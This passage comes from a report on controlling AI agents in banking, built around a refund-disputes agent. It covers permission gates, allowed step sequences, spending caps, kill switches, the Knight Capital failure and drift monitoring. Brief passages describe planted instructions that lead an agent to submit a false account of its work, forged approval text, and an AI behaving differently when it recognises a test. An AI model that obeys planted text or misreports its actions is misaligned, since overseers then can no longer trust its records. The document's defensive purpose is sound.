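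The engine weighs five factors: reversibility, financial materiality, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and how new or abnormal the action is. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, observes that the last factor means little unless the bank already has a record of normal behaviour. (Treblle sells software that records such traffic.)

According to Boksic, some of SAFR's controls are exact, such as a limit on exposure, while others are often probabilistic, such as a check on the quality of the agent's evidence. If a model scores that evidence, its errors can lead the gate to make the wrong decision. A bank can limit this risk by allowing probabilistic controls only to tighten a decision. A poor evidence score could then send a £40 refund to a person, but a good score could never release a refund that breaks an exact rule.

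The white paper acknowledges that an attacker who plants instructions in a document may get the agent to submit a false but consistent account of its work in the envelope. The bank can compare that account with records the agent does not produce. If the envelope lists a check of the hotel's booking record but the bank's network logs contain no such request, the gate should refuse the refund.

Banks can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. With native integration, the agent produces a governance record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. A gateway suits a purchased agent whose code the bank cannot change, although the request alone may contain little of the evidence behind it. Native integration can supply that evidence, but the bank still has to make the refund system reject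 any request without a decision from the gate.

The white paper also criticises how banks currently escalate cases. Boksic quotes its description of "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline or audit record. Sending an email does not count as escalation here if the agent then carries on.

Member companies have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, wealth management and client engagement. The published summaries include no error rates or losses. Eight large firms were involved, which is reasonable evidence that the design fits how such institutions work, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm.

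*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot inspect the limits such a gate enforces unless the bank publishes or shares a statement of what the agent may do. Internal auditors would need the same statement, because without it they could confirm only that the gate followed its rules.

### Letting only permitted next steps run

Some faults are in the order of the steps. Posting a refund is acceptable after the agent has checked the evidence and unacceptable before, even if the refund itself looks identical. Szpruch and colleagues deal with this by describing each use of an agent as a transition system:

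*W* = (*s*₀, *S*, *Π*, *δ*)

The run begins in state *s*₀, one of the set of possible states *S*. *Π* is the set of steps the agent might take, and the rule *δ* gives the next state for each state and step. A state contains only the information the controls need, such as the sensitivity of the data, the tier and whether a person has approved. Each step can also carry a label showing whether it reads, computes, writes or sends something, because a tool that is harmless for looking up an account may be dangerous for changing one.

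For the £450 refund, the disputes team might define the system like this:

| State of the claim | Permitted step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Read the payment and the evidence | Evidence read |
| Evidence read | Look for more evidence | Evidence read |
| Evidence read | Apply the dispute rules and calculate the refund | Over £300, not approved |
| Over £300, not approved | Ask for approval | Waiting |
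| Waiting | None for the agent; a reviewer approves | Approved |
| Approved | Post the refund | Refund posted |
| Refund posted | Write to the customer | Closed |

No row leads from "not approved" to "refund posted". The model can still request that the refund be posted, but the software will not run the request and can move the claim to an escalation state, where a person takes over. The forged statement of committee approval in the earlier credit example would also fail, because only an approval event in the bank's own system can change the state, not text in a document.

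The approach also reduces the amount of testing. The disputes agent has four capabilities, and a four-step run could call them in 256 orders (4⁴), counting repeats. A ten-step run has more than a million. Testers cannot try every order, but they can check that the software enforces each row of a short table.

However, the state "evidence read" shows only that the agent opened the hotel's record, and the agent may still have misread the date. The software also ignores anything the designers left out of the state, so if the table has no entry for a recent bereavement, it cannot route a bereaved customer's claim differently. A very strict table also causes problems. The table above has no route back to the evidence, so if the hotel sends a new document after the agent has calculated the refund, the claim would have to go to a person unless the team added and tested such a route.

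### The 48-case test

Gong and colleagues tested a prototype of their gate on 48 fixed cases, 12 in each of four areas: treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. In each area, two requests were proper and nine were improper. In the remaining case, the payment was proper but the other party failed to deliver. They ran every case through three arrangements. In the first, the agent had direct access to the system that executes payments. In the second, the software that coordinates the agent's steps checked the request beforehand, an arrangement they call prompt policy. The third used the separate gate.

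| Arrangement | Improper requests let through (of 36) | Proper requests passed (of 8) | Failed deliveries marked complete (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agent | 36 | 8 | 4 |
| Prompt-based policy | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Separate gate | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The nine types of improper request were an excessive amount, an asset outside the mandate, a changed recipient, an expired mandate, an outdated policy, a missing approval, a planted instruction, a changed payment route and a reused permission. Each type appeared once in each of the four areas. The prompt-based version stopped four types and missed the other five, which gives the 20 failures (5 × 4). The 56% is therefore the share of request types that this version had no check for, and does not estimate the chance that a prompt fails.

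The test used no language model. The researchers wrote the requests in advance, and even the prompt-based version was ordinary code performing a fixed set of checks. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a model disobeys its instructions or how often an attacker would succeed. It does show that the mechanism works as designed. A permission tied to the exact proposal stops a change made between the check and the payment, which would get through if nothing tied the two together.

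Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they built all three arrangements themselves and left out simultaneous requests, stolen keys, collusion and attacks on the gate. The eight proper requests are too few to show how often a gate would block legitimate work. A gate that wrongly refused 30% of proper requests would have about a 6% chance of approving all eight if they were chosen at random (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058).

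A bank can reuse the nine types as an acceptance test. The disputes team could run them against its own refund system before launch, then repeat them with the live agent and with several requests arriving at once. Any improper request that gets through would show which check is missing.

The paper also proposes that a blockchain, a ledger shared between organisations, could enforce permissions and record payments. In a sample of 1,193 public blockchain payments, an outsider could see the payer, recipient and amount, but not whether an institution had authorised the payment. Gong and colleagues see less use for a blockchain where one institution controls all the relevant systems, as a bank largely does when it credits refunds to its own customers.

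### Kinds of limit and who may lift them

Besanson (2026) proposes recording each constraint's source, what it tests, when the software tests it and what happens if the test fails. The software then applies the constraint before, during or after an action, and a separate component handles escalations. This is useful for an owner because breaching a limit with no planned response only raises an alert.

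In Gong and colleagues' scheme, business functions own the mandates, risk and compliance staff define or challenge what is allowed, and technology staff make sure no action bypasses the gate. The table shows one way the disputes team could divide the work on that basis.

| Limit | Example | Who in the first line sets it | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools and data | The disputed payment, but not salary history | Owner, by request to security staff | Owner and security staff together |
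| Value cap | £20,000 of unreviewed refunds a day | Owner | Owner and second line together |
| Rate cap | 60 small refunds an hour | Operations lead in the disputes team | Owner, up to a ceiling agreed with the second line |
| Time window | No refunds during ledger maintenance | Operations lead | Operations lead, once the ledger is available |
| Order of steps | No refund before the agent opens the evidence | Owner, with the team's engineers | Owner and second line, after new tests |
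| Spending budget | £1 of computing per claim | Owner | Owner |
| Reduced autonomy | The agent proposes refunds but cannot post them | Owner or monitoring staff | Owner, with the monitor's agreement |
| Full stop | The gate refuses every request from the agent | Anyone on duty in the team | Owner, after the second line has seen the cause |

The spending budget limits the cost of running the agent, not the size of the customer's refund. Normal use was estimated earlier at 12p a claim, so a £1 budget allows about eight times that. This is enough for a difficult case but not for an agent that searches in a loop all night. A limit on the number of steps has a similar effect.

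Anyone on duty can stop the agent, but very few people can restart it. A mistaken stop creates some hours of manual work for the team, while a mistaken restart may repeat the original fault. Reducing the agent's autonomy is often a better first response than stopping it, because the agent can keep gathering evidence while people post the refunds.

Stopping an agent must also cancel the permissions that the gate has already issued. Suppose each permission lasts five minutes and the gate issues ten a minute during a fault. If the refund system is slow, 50 refunds might still be waiting when someone stops the agent, and £2,000 would go out unless the refund system also checks for cancelled permissions. Gong and colleagues want banks to decide in advance how quickly a cancellation must spread and what happens to permissions already in use.

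Vendors now include stop mechanisms in their products. Fiserv's agentOS, which two institutions were running in a trial version by August, includes kill switches, according to PYMNTS. The disputes team should still rehearse a stop, time it, and confirm that the refund system rejects requests afterwards.

The engineers who maintain the gate can remove every limit at once by changing its code, a power the table does not list. Gong and colleagues want the same separation of duties for those changes as for payments. For a large increase in the agent's authority, they suggest requiring more approvers and a delay before it takes effect. The delay gives someone time to object, but the approvers' signatures prove only that the right people approved the change, which may still be a bad one.

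### A daily cap, worked through

If the disputes agent works every day of a 30-day month, its unreviewed refunds normally total £12,000 a day (£360,000 ÷ 30). The £17,000 used earlier spreads the same money over 21 working days. Suppose the team sets a hard cap of £20,000 a day, and just after midnight a fault makes the agent repeat £40 refunds ten times a minute. The fault pays out £400 a minute and reaches the cap after 50 minutes and 500 refunds. (Genuine refunds in that time would bring the stop forward by about a minute.)

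The bank loses up to £20,000 before any recoveries, but a fault that ran until staff found it the next day would cost many times as much. If the fault began late in the day, after £12,000 of ordinary refunds, only £8,000 of the allowance would be left and the fault would stop after 20 minutes.

The reset at midnight is a weakness. A fault that began at 11:45 pm would pay out £6,000 before the total returned to zero and another £20,000 afterwards. A rolling 24-hour total would stop it after about 20 minutes and £8,000. The agent should also stay stopped until a person restarts it, because the fault could resume if the cap lifted automatically the next morning.

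An hourly cap would stop this fault sooner. The agent posts 300 small refunds a day, an average of 12.5 an hour. Even if the busiest hour has 30, a cap of 60 would leave ample room for normal refunds and stop the fault after six minutes and £2,400 in refunds. If the fault kept refunding the same purchase, a rule that total refunds cannot exceed the original payment would block the second attempt, limiting the loss to £40. The daily cap matters more for faults that spread across different customers or are slow enough to stay under the hourly cap.

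A cap can fail when several copies of an agent share it. Suppose ten copies check the total at the same moment and each finds £40 left. If each then posts a £40 refund, the bank exceeds its cap by £360. If the payments and the amount left were £50,000 instead, the bank would exceed its cap by £450,000.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) addresses this with a system called MasuGate, which records the decision together with its effect on shared limits and never gives the agent a reusable permission. A gate that issued permissions for later use would have to reserve the £40 at once and return it to the allowance if the permission expired.

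### False stops, outages and manual work

A limit that never stops legitimate work is probably too loose, but a limit will not stay in place if it stops such work often. If claims doubled after Christmas, the agent would have £24,000 of small refunds to post each day. It would reach the £20,000 cap after 500 of them, leaving 100 customers waiting. Individual rules also block legitimate refunds. If the gate wrongly refused 0.5% of the month's 9,800 correct refunds, staff would have 49 to sort out, which would take about eight hours at ten minutes each.

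The larger danger is that staff start to treat every stop as a nuisance and ask for higher limits. The owner should therefore count the false stops under each reason code. If one rule causes most of them, the team can correct that rule without changing the others.

A trial can expose many of these problems before a new limit takes effect. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026), which designs a gate for agents in financial markets, puts a "shadow mode" between testing and enforcement. The disputes team would log which refunds the new rule would have stopped, while the existing controls stayed in force. A month-long trial would cover 10,000 claims, including unusual ones that nobody had thought to test. The paper also includes a rollback step, so the team could return to the previous rule if the new one caused trouble.

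The gate can also fail. Gong and colleagues want it to fail closed, so that the agent cannot act if the gate cannot verify the mandate, policy, approval or account state. This is clearly right for refunds, since most customers can wait an hour and the alternative is an agent with no limits.

Blocking every action when the gate fails is less clearly right for an agent that freezes accounts when it detects a theft, because the thief can keep spending while the agent cannot act. The agent's owner needs a safe fallback for each action. This could be a simple rule in the payment system that holds large transfers to new recipients until the gate recovers.

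Staff must also be able to work without the agent. If the disputes team had to process about 480 claims each working day by hand, at 15 minutes each, it would need 15 people, and few banks would keep that many spare. The fallback plan should put unauthorised payments first because they have a short legal deadline.

Gong and colleagues insist that a bank define this manual route before an outage, including who may authorise a refund and what evidence they must keep. Otherwise, an employee whose refund the gate had blocked could wait for an outage, or claim that there was one, and post it by hand. The refund system should therefore apply the same caps to staff, and a second person should approve large manual refunds. When the gate recovers, it needs a record of every refund staff paid by hand, or the agent may pick up a claim that is still open and refund it a second time.

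### Permitted actions that are still wrong

Suppose the agent misreads a delivery date and proposes a £40 refund to a customer who received the goods. The gate will let the refund through because the agent has the right identity and mandate, the policy is current, the amount is below every limit, and the money goes to the account that paid. All the wrong small refunds in a normal month pass the gate's checks in the same way.

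A gate that covers only payments misses wrongful refusals, just as a threshold on refunds does. The team can partly fix this by requiring permission for refusals too. The gate could then check that the agent opened all the evidence and that a person reviewed any large refusal, but it could not check whether the agent judged the evidence correctly.

Gong and colleagues separate what software can enforce from what it can only record and what people have to judge. Software can enforce a £300 threshold. It can verify that a courier signed a delivery record, but not that the parcel arrived. People have to judge whether £300 is a sensible threshold and whether the reviewer understood the claim. If the disputes team writes a policy that unfairly refuses claims without a receipt, the software will apply it to every customer.

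A gate can also make a bad rule harder to notice, because every record will show that the agent complied. The owner needs information from outside the gate, such as complaints, merchants' objections and a sample of closed claims that staff reassess from the original evidence.

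## Controls before the action compared with review afterwards

In a normal month, the small refunds made in error pass every check before payment, so the disputes team can find them only by reviewing closed claims. The bank can tolerate this while errors are occasional. A fault that repeats all night costs far more, because refunds are paid faster than anyone reviews them.

### What each kind of control does well

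Harm that can't be undone calls for an embedded control. Nagaraj and Lee's test is whether a financial reserve could make good the harm. A reserve can cover wrong refunds, but it can't retrieve a customer file that an agent has sent to a stranger. Preventive controls also make customers wait, take up reviewers' time and sometimes block actions that should go ahead.

Later review costs far less. Checking a sample of 100 closed claims at £4 each costs £400, while approving all 10,000 in advance would cost £40,000. The reviewer also has information that nobody had at the time, which may include an objection from the merchant or a missing signature that the courier has since found. A reviewer can also compare a month of claims and see a pattern that no single claim shows. But by then the customer has already received the money, or has been refused and given up.

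### How long a fault runs

A simple model gives the loss from a repeating fault:

*L* = *f* × *v* × *t* × (1 − *r*)

*f* is the number of faulty actions per hour, *v* their average value, *t* the hours until the bank stops them, and *r* the share of the money it recovers. The £40 refund, repeated ten times a minute, pays out £24,000 an hour. The table assumes the refunds start just after midnight.

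| What stops the fault | Time running | Paid out | Lost after 90% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cap of 60 refunds | 6 minutes | £2,400 | £240 |
| Daily cap of £20,000 | 50 minutes | £20,000 | £2,000 |
| Staff who arrive at 9 am | 9 hours | £216,000 | £21,600 |
| A review 24 hours later | 24 hours | £576,000 | £57,600 |

Even if the bank recovers 90% of the money, the 24-hour fault costs more than twice the £27,200 that the agent wrongly refunds in a normal month. The recovery rate would probably be lower, since customers would have had longer to spend the money.

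Losses from the agent's ordinary errors on small refunds build up much more slowly. The agent makes 180 of these errors a month, or one every four hours, at a cost of £10 an hour. Finding them a week late therefore costs £1,680, whereas the same delay with the repeating fault would cost about £4 million.

### What a sample can find

If a share *e* of claims is wrong, a random sample of *n* claims has a 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of containing at least one error. The reviewer still has to recognise the error, so the table also shows the chance of catching at least one when reviewers notice only 60% of errors.

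| Claims sampled | 2% of claims wrong | Same, but reviewers notice 60% | 0.1% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 21% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 70% | 10% |
| 500 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 39% |

A sample of 100 can thus show that the agent makes mistakes, but it is likely to miss a rare one. Reviewing five claims each working day takes about as much effort as reviewing 100 at the end of the month, and it finds new faults sooner. If an update makes the agent get half of all refunds wrong, the next day's five claims have a 97% chance of including at least one error.

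A reviewer can find an error without finding its cause. If an agent misreads a delivery date and gets a customer's refund wrong, the courier may have started putting the month before the day, the supplier may have updated the model, or someone may have edited the prompt. The error may also be a one-off. Correcting the refund doesn't address any of these possible causes.

Suppose a quarter of the errors come from the courier's new date format, and these errors affect 0.5% of claims. A reviewer would need to see at least two of them to notice a resemblance, and a sample of 100 claims has only about a 9% chance of containing that many. Raising that chance to 87% would take a sample of about 700 claims. Treating the first error as a lead and searching the records for other claims that involved the same courier takes much less work.

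That search justifies the £400 cost of the reviews. The sample contains two wrong refunds on average, worth £80 if both are small, so recovering the money would not cover that cost. Fixing the fault that causes a quarter of the small-refund errors would save £1,800 a month.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading has a well-documented case of a firm that watched a fault happen and could not stop it. Knight Capital Americas was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US securities regulator settled the case, describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.)

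Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the market until the whole order was filled. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

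On 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, an old function that no longer detected when an order had been filled. The router made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The router kept trading while Knight's engineers looked for the problem. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

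Knight had a detective control, a monitoring tool that displayed positions after each trade. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in a single account. The tool had no link to the router, sent no alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to memorize them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the positions grew at an even pace, Knight passed that limit within the first second.

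Knight's systems began sending staff emails at about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. The 97 emails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. In the loss model, *t* runs until someone stops the fault, so the unread emails did not shorten it.

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already covered both kinds of control. It required brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceeded capital limits or looked erroneous or duplicated. It also required them to review regularly whether the controls worked, and the chief executive to certify them each year. Knight fell short on both because it had checks upstream of the router but no adequate check on the orders leaving it, and had never considered in its reviews that the router might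 malfunction. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm repaired that system but did not check whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised it for fixing only the problem that had occurred.

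### How far the precedent carries

The arguments for an enforced cap and for a second check on updates apply well to the disputes agent, but much of the rest does not.

Software could have detected Knight's fault with an exact test, by comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A similar count would catch the repeated £40 refund, but not a refund based on a misread date. Knight is therefore good evidence for caps and duplicate checks, but is little help in deciding whether a person should approve each of the agent's judgements. The router's old code also failed the same way whenever an order triggered it, whereas an agent may misread one document and read the next correctly.

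Knight was also not under attack, whereas Nagaraj and Lee expect the worst losses from agents to involve an adversary who adapts to the controls, in which case past errors are a weak guide to future ones. They add that a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

Speed is another difference. Few disputes agents could do as much in 45 minutes as Knight's router did, and a team that handles 480 claims a day has some chance of noticing a problem itself. An enforcement order also covers only one failure at one firm, so we cannot tell from it how often similar controls succeed or how much legitimate business they block.

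### Discrimination that no single decision reveals

A check on a single order could have caught Knight's duplicate orders, but other harm exists only across many decisions taken together. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue that every agent in a bank can obey its own rules while the bank as a whole treats one group of customers worse, and they use a small lending example to prove that this is possible.

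Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has shorter credit histories, so the bank's estimates for it are less certain. Each agent cautiously marks down an uncertain estimate:

*r̂* = *μ* − *λs* + *ε*

*μ* is the estimated creditworthiness, *s* the uncertainty, *λ* the agent's caution and *ε* random error. If *λ* = 0.3 and there is no random error, an applicant with a long history (*s* = 0.30) and one with a short history (*s* = 0.65), both estimated at 0.60, score 0.51 and 0.405 respectively. With a cut-off of 0.45, the bank lends to the first and turns down the second.

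The control on each agent asks whether applicants with the same final score get the same decision. They always do, so the agent passes every time. The gap appears only when someone compares approval rates across the two groups. (The example would work with a single agent. What it needs is a check that looks at one decision at a time.)

The paper also simulates 200 such agents, which become more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap in approval rates grows from 5 percentage points to 41, although no agent breaks its own rules. When software monitors the overall gap and reduces the authority of the agents contributing most to it, the gap stays at 5.2 points.

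The paper acknowledges that these figures are not a forecast for a bank. The agents are simple formulas, and the simulation makes them more cautious by design, so it shows the effects of such a drift but not whether it would happen. The monitoring software also has immediate access to the true gap, whereas a real bank may not know which group a customer belongs to and would have to wait for enough decisions to accumulate.

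In card disputes, customers who struggle to find a receipt, such as the bereaved customers mentioned earlier, could be in the same position as the applicants with short credit histories, and their refusal letters would all look correct.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also test a way to notice drift sooner, by comparing the agents' mix of decisions with the mix the bank expects:

*M*₂ = 1 − *D*(observed, expected) ÷ log 2

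*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *M*₂ is 1 when the mixes are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. In the simulation, this index gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted forbidden actions. The test favours the index, because the simulated agents always change their mix of permitted actions before they take any forbidden ones.

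A bank would also have to choose its alarm level carefully. Suppose an agent normally grants 70% of claims, refuses 20% and asks for more evidence on 10%. If grants fall to 60% and refusals rise to 30%, *M*₂ drops only to 0.99, although the agent is refusing 50% more customers. The index would miss a change in which customers the agent refuses if the overall shares stayed the same.

This kind of monitoring falls between controls before the action and review afterwards. It comes too late to protect the customers affected by the decisions it counts, but it can restrict the agent before the agent makes more.

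### Whether a reviewer can reconstruct a decision

A reviewer who finds a wrong refund or a suspicious pattern has to work out why the agent acted as it did. Han uses the term "Verifiability Gap" for the difference between the evidence a bank needs to justify a decision and the evidence it has kept. Han's four studies suggest that the gap can arise even when no one at the bank makes a mistake.

Rerunning a case during a later review may not reproduce the original decision, because the model may have changed. Han ran 32 invented financial cases through four releases of the same commercial model over 185 days. By the third release, the usual verdict had changed in three of the 32 cases, and the fourth release differed on other cases. The provider had also withdrawn the setting that makes output less random, so customers could no longer request a tightly controlled rerun.

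Refitting changed decisions even for a simple credit formula, as the earlier example of an applicant near the lending threshold showed. When Han refitted the formula with more data and the same code, its overall accuracy barely moved, but 23 of 1,937 decisions changed, all for applicants close to a cut-off. Keeping the old version solved the problem for the applicant in the example, because it still reproduced the original refusal.

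Han also measured how much the arrangement of agents affects the verdict. With the same small model and its randomness turned down, a single agent and a chain of ten each reproduced their own verdicts on every run, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. A reviewer who has the model and the inputs but not the order in which the agents worked may therefore get a different verdict when rerunning a case.

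A successful rerun can also mislead. In one test on 32 real credit applications, a small model gave the same decisions and the same written record every time, which would have earned it a perfect score for consistency. But it had approved every applicant, including 12 whom the earlier credit formula would have refused.

The samples are small, and most of the tests of agent chains used models far weaker than those a bank would choose today, so the percentages may not carry over. Regardless of scale, a bank cannot rerun a model it no longer has.

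To judge whether a refund was right, a disputes reviewer needs the evidence as it stood that day, but often doesn't need to rerun the agent. They need the old version of the agent only to find out why it went wrong or to test whether a fix would have helped. The records below, which build on Han's list, cover both purposes.

| Record | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The claim and documents, as the agent received them | Whether the decision was right on that evidence |
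| The reply from every tool | Whether the agent misread the data or received bad data |
| What each step or agent passed to the next | Where the error entered |
| Model version, prompt, settings and arrangement of agents | Whether a change caused the error |
| Rules, thresholds and approvals in force | Whether another control should have stopped it |
| Later complaints, objections and recoveries | Whether the decision was wrong after all, and what it cost |

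Tool replies are easy to overlook. If the agent looked up a parcel on the courier's website in March, the page may have changed by June. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) therefore save the reply itself, and a rerun reads the saved copy. Each log entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so later alterations can be detected. In their prototype, a compressed record of eight events is about 1.1 kilobytes. At that size, 10,000 claims a month would need about 11 megabytes, although scanned receipts would add a great deal. Rhodes and Kang work for a company in this field and describe the prototype as preliminary. Their guarantees depend on every action passing through the recorder.

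Han says that a bank whose vendor won't provide the old model can run a model on its own machines or delegate less. Han also proposes that banks rely more on limits to what an agent can do as they become less sure that its explanations are faithful, but has not tested this.

### When later review is enough

A direct test of the two approaches would split similar claims between them, plant the same faults in both, and compare losses, delays and staff time. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a similar test of limits on an agent's authority, which would measure false stops and customer delay, among other things, but they have not run it. They note that a bank testing its own scheme would like it to succeed, so they want the bank to register its hypotheses in advance and work with outside academics who can publish whatever the result.

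For now, a bank has to choose between controls before the action and review afterwards based on the kind of errors the agent could make. Review afterwards is enough if the errors are small, independent of one another and soon noticed, and if the bank can undo them and the reviewer has the records to judge them.

Independence is the hardest of these to be sure of. If each of the 9,000 small £40 refunds independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the month's loss will stay between about £6,200 and £8,200 in 19 months out of 20, which the bank can budget for. If one bad update makes them all wrong, the loss is £360,000. The team cannot rule out such an update, so it should rely on later review for small refunds only with a cap in place.

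| Action | Can the bank undo it? | How would anyone notice? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to £300 | Usually | Sampling | Later review, under a cap |
| Refund over £300 | Usually, but each error costs more | Sampling | Approval first |
| Small claim refused | Yes, if someone reopens it | A complaint or sampling | Later review, with a comparison between groups |
| Large claim refused | Only in part, if the customer has gone without the money | A complaint | Approval first |
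| Payment to an unfamiliar account | Often not | A complaint, probably too late | A block, or approval first |

The line for refunds follows from the cost of review and the line for refusals from the customer's loss, both covered earlier.

### What the findings should change

Review after the action provides the error and recovery rates used to set the approval threshold, so the team should recalculate the threshold when either rate changes. If the bank recovers less money than it assumed, the team should also raise the agent's irreversibility score. An error that appears in several agents on the same day is a reason to assess their blast radius together.

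The daily cap should also be lower when the team reviews closed claims less often. A fault that paid out slightly less than £20,000 a day would never reach the cap, so the team might lose nearly £20,000 before noticing it with daily reviews, or nearly £140,000 with weekly reviews.

The sample should also include refunds that the gate blocked, because paid refunds alone can show that the limits were too loose but not that they were too strict.

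Banks should avoid responding to an incident the way Knight responded to its 2011 loss. If the disputes agent pays a claim twice because a confirmation went missing, a rule against duplicate refunds will fix that agent. The second line should also find out which other agents in the bank retry a payment when they receive no reply, starting with those that send money to outside accounts.
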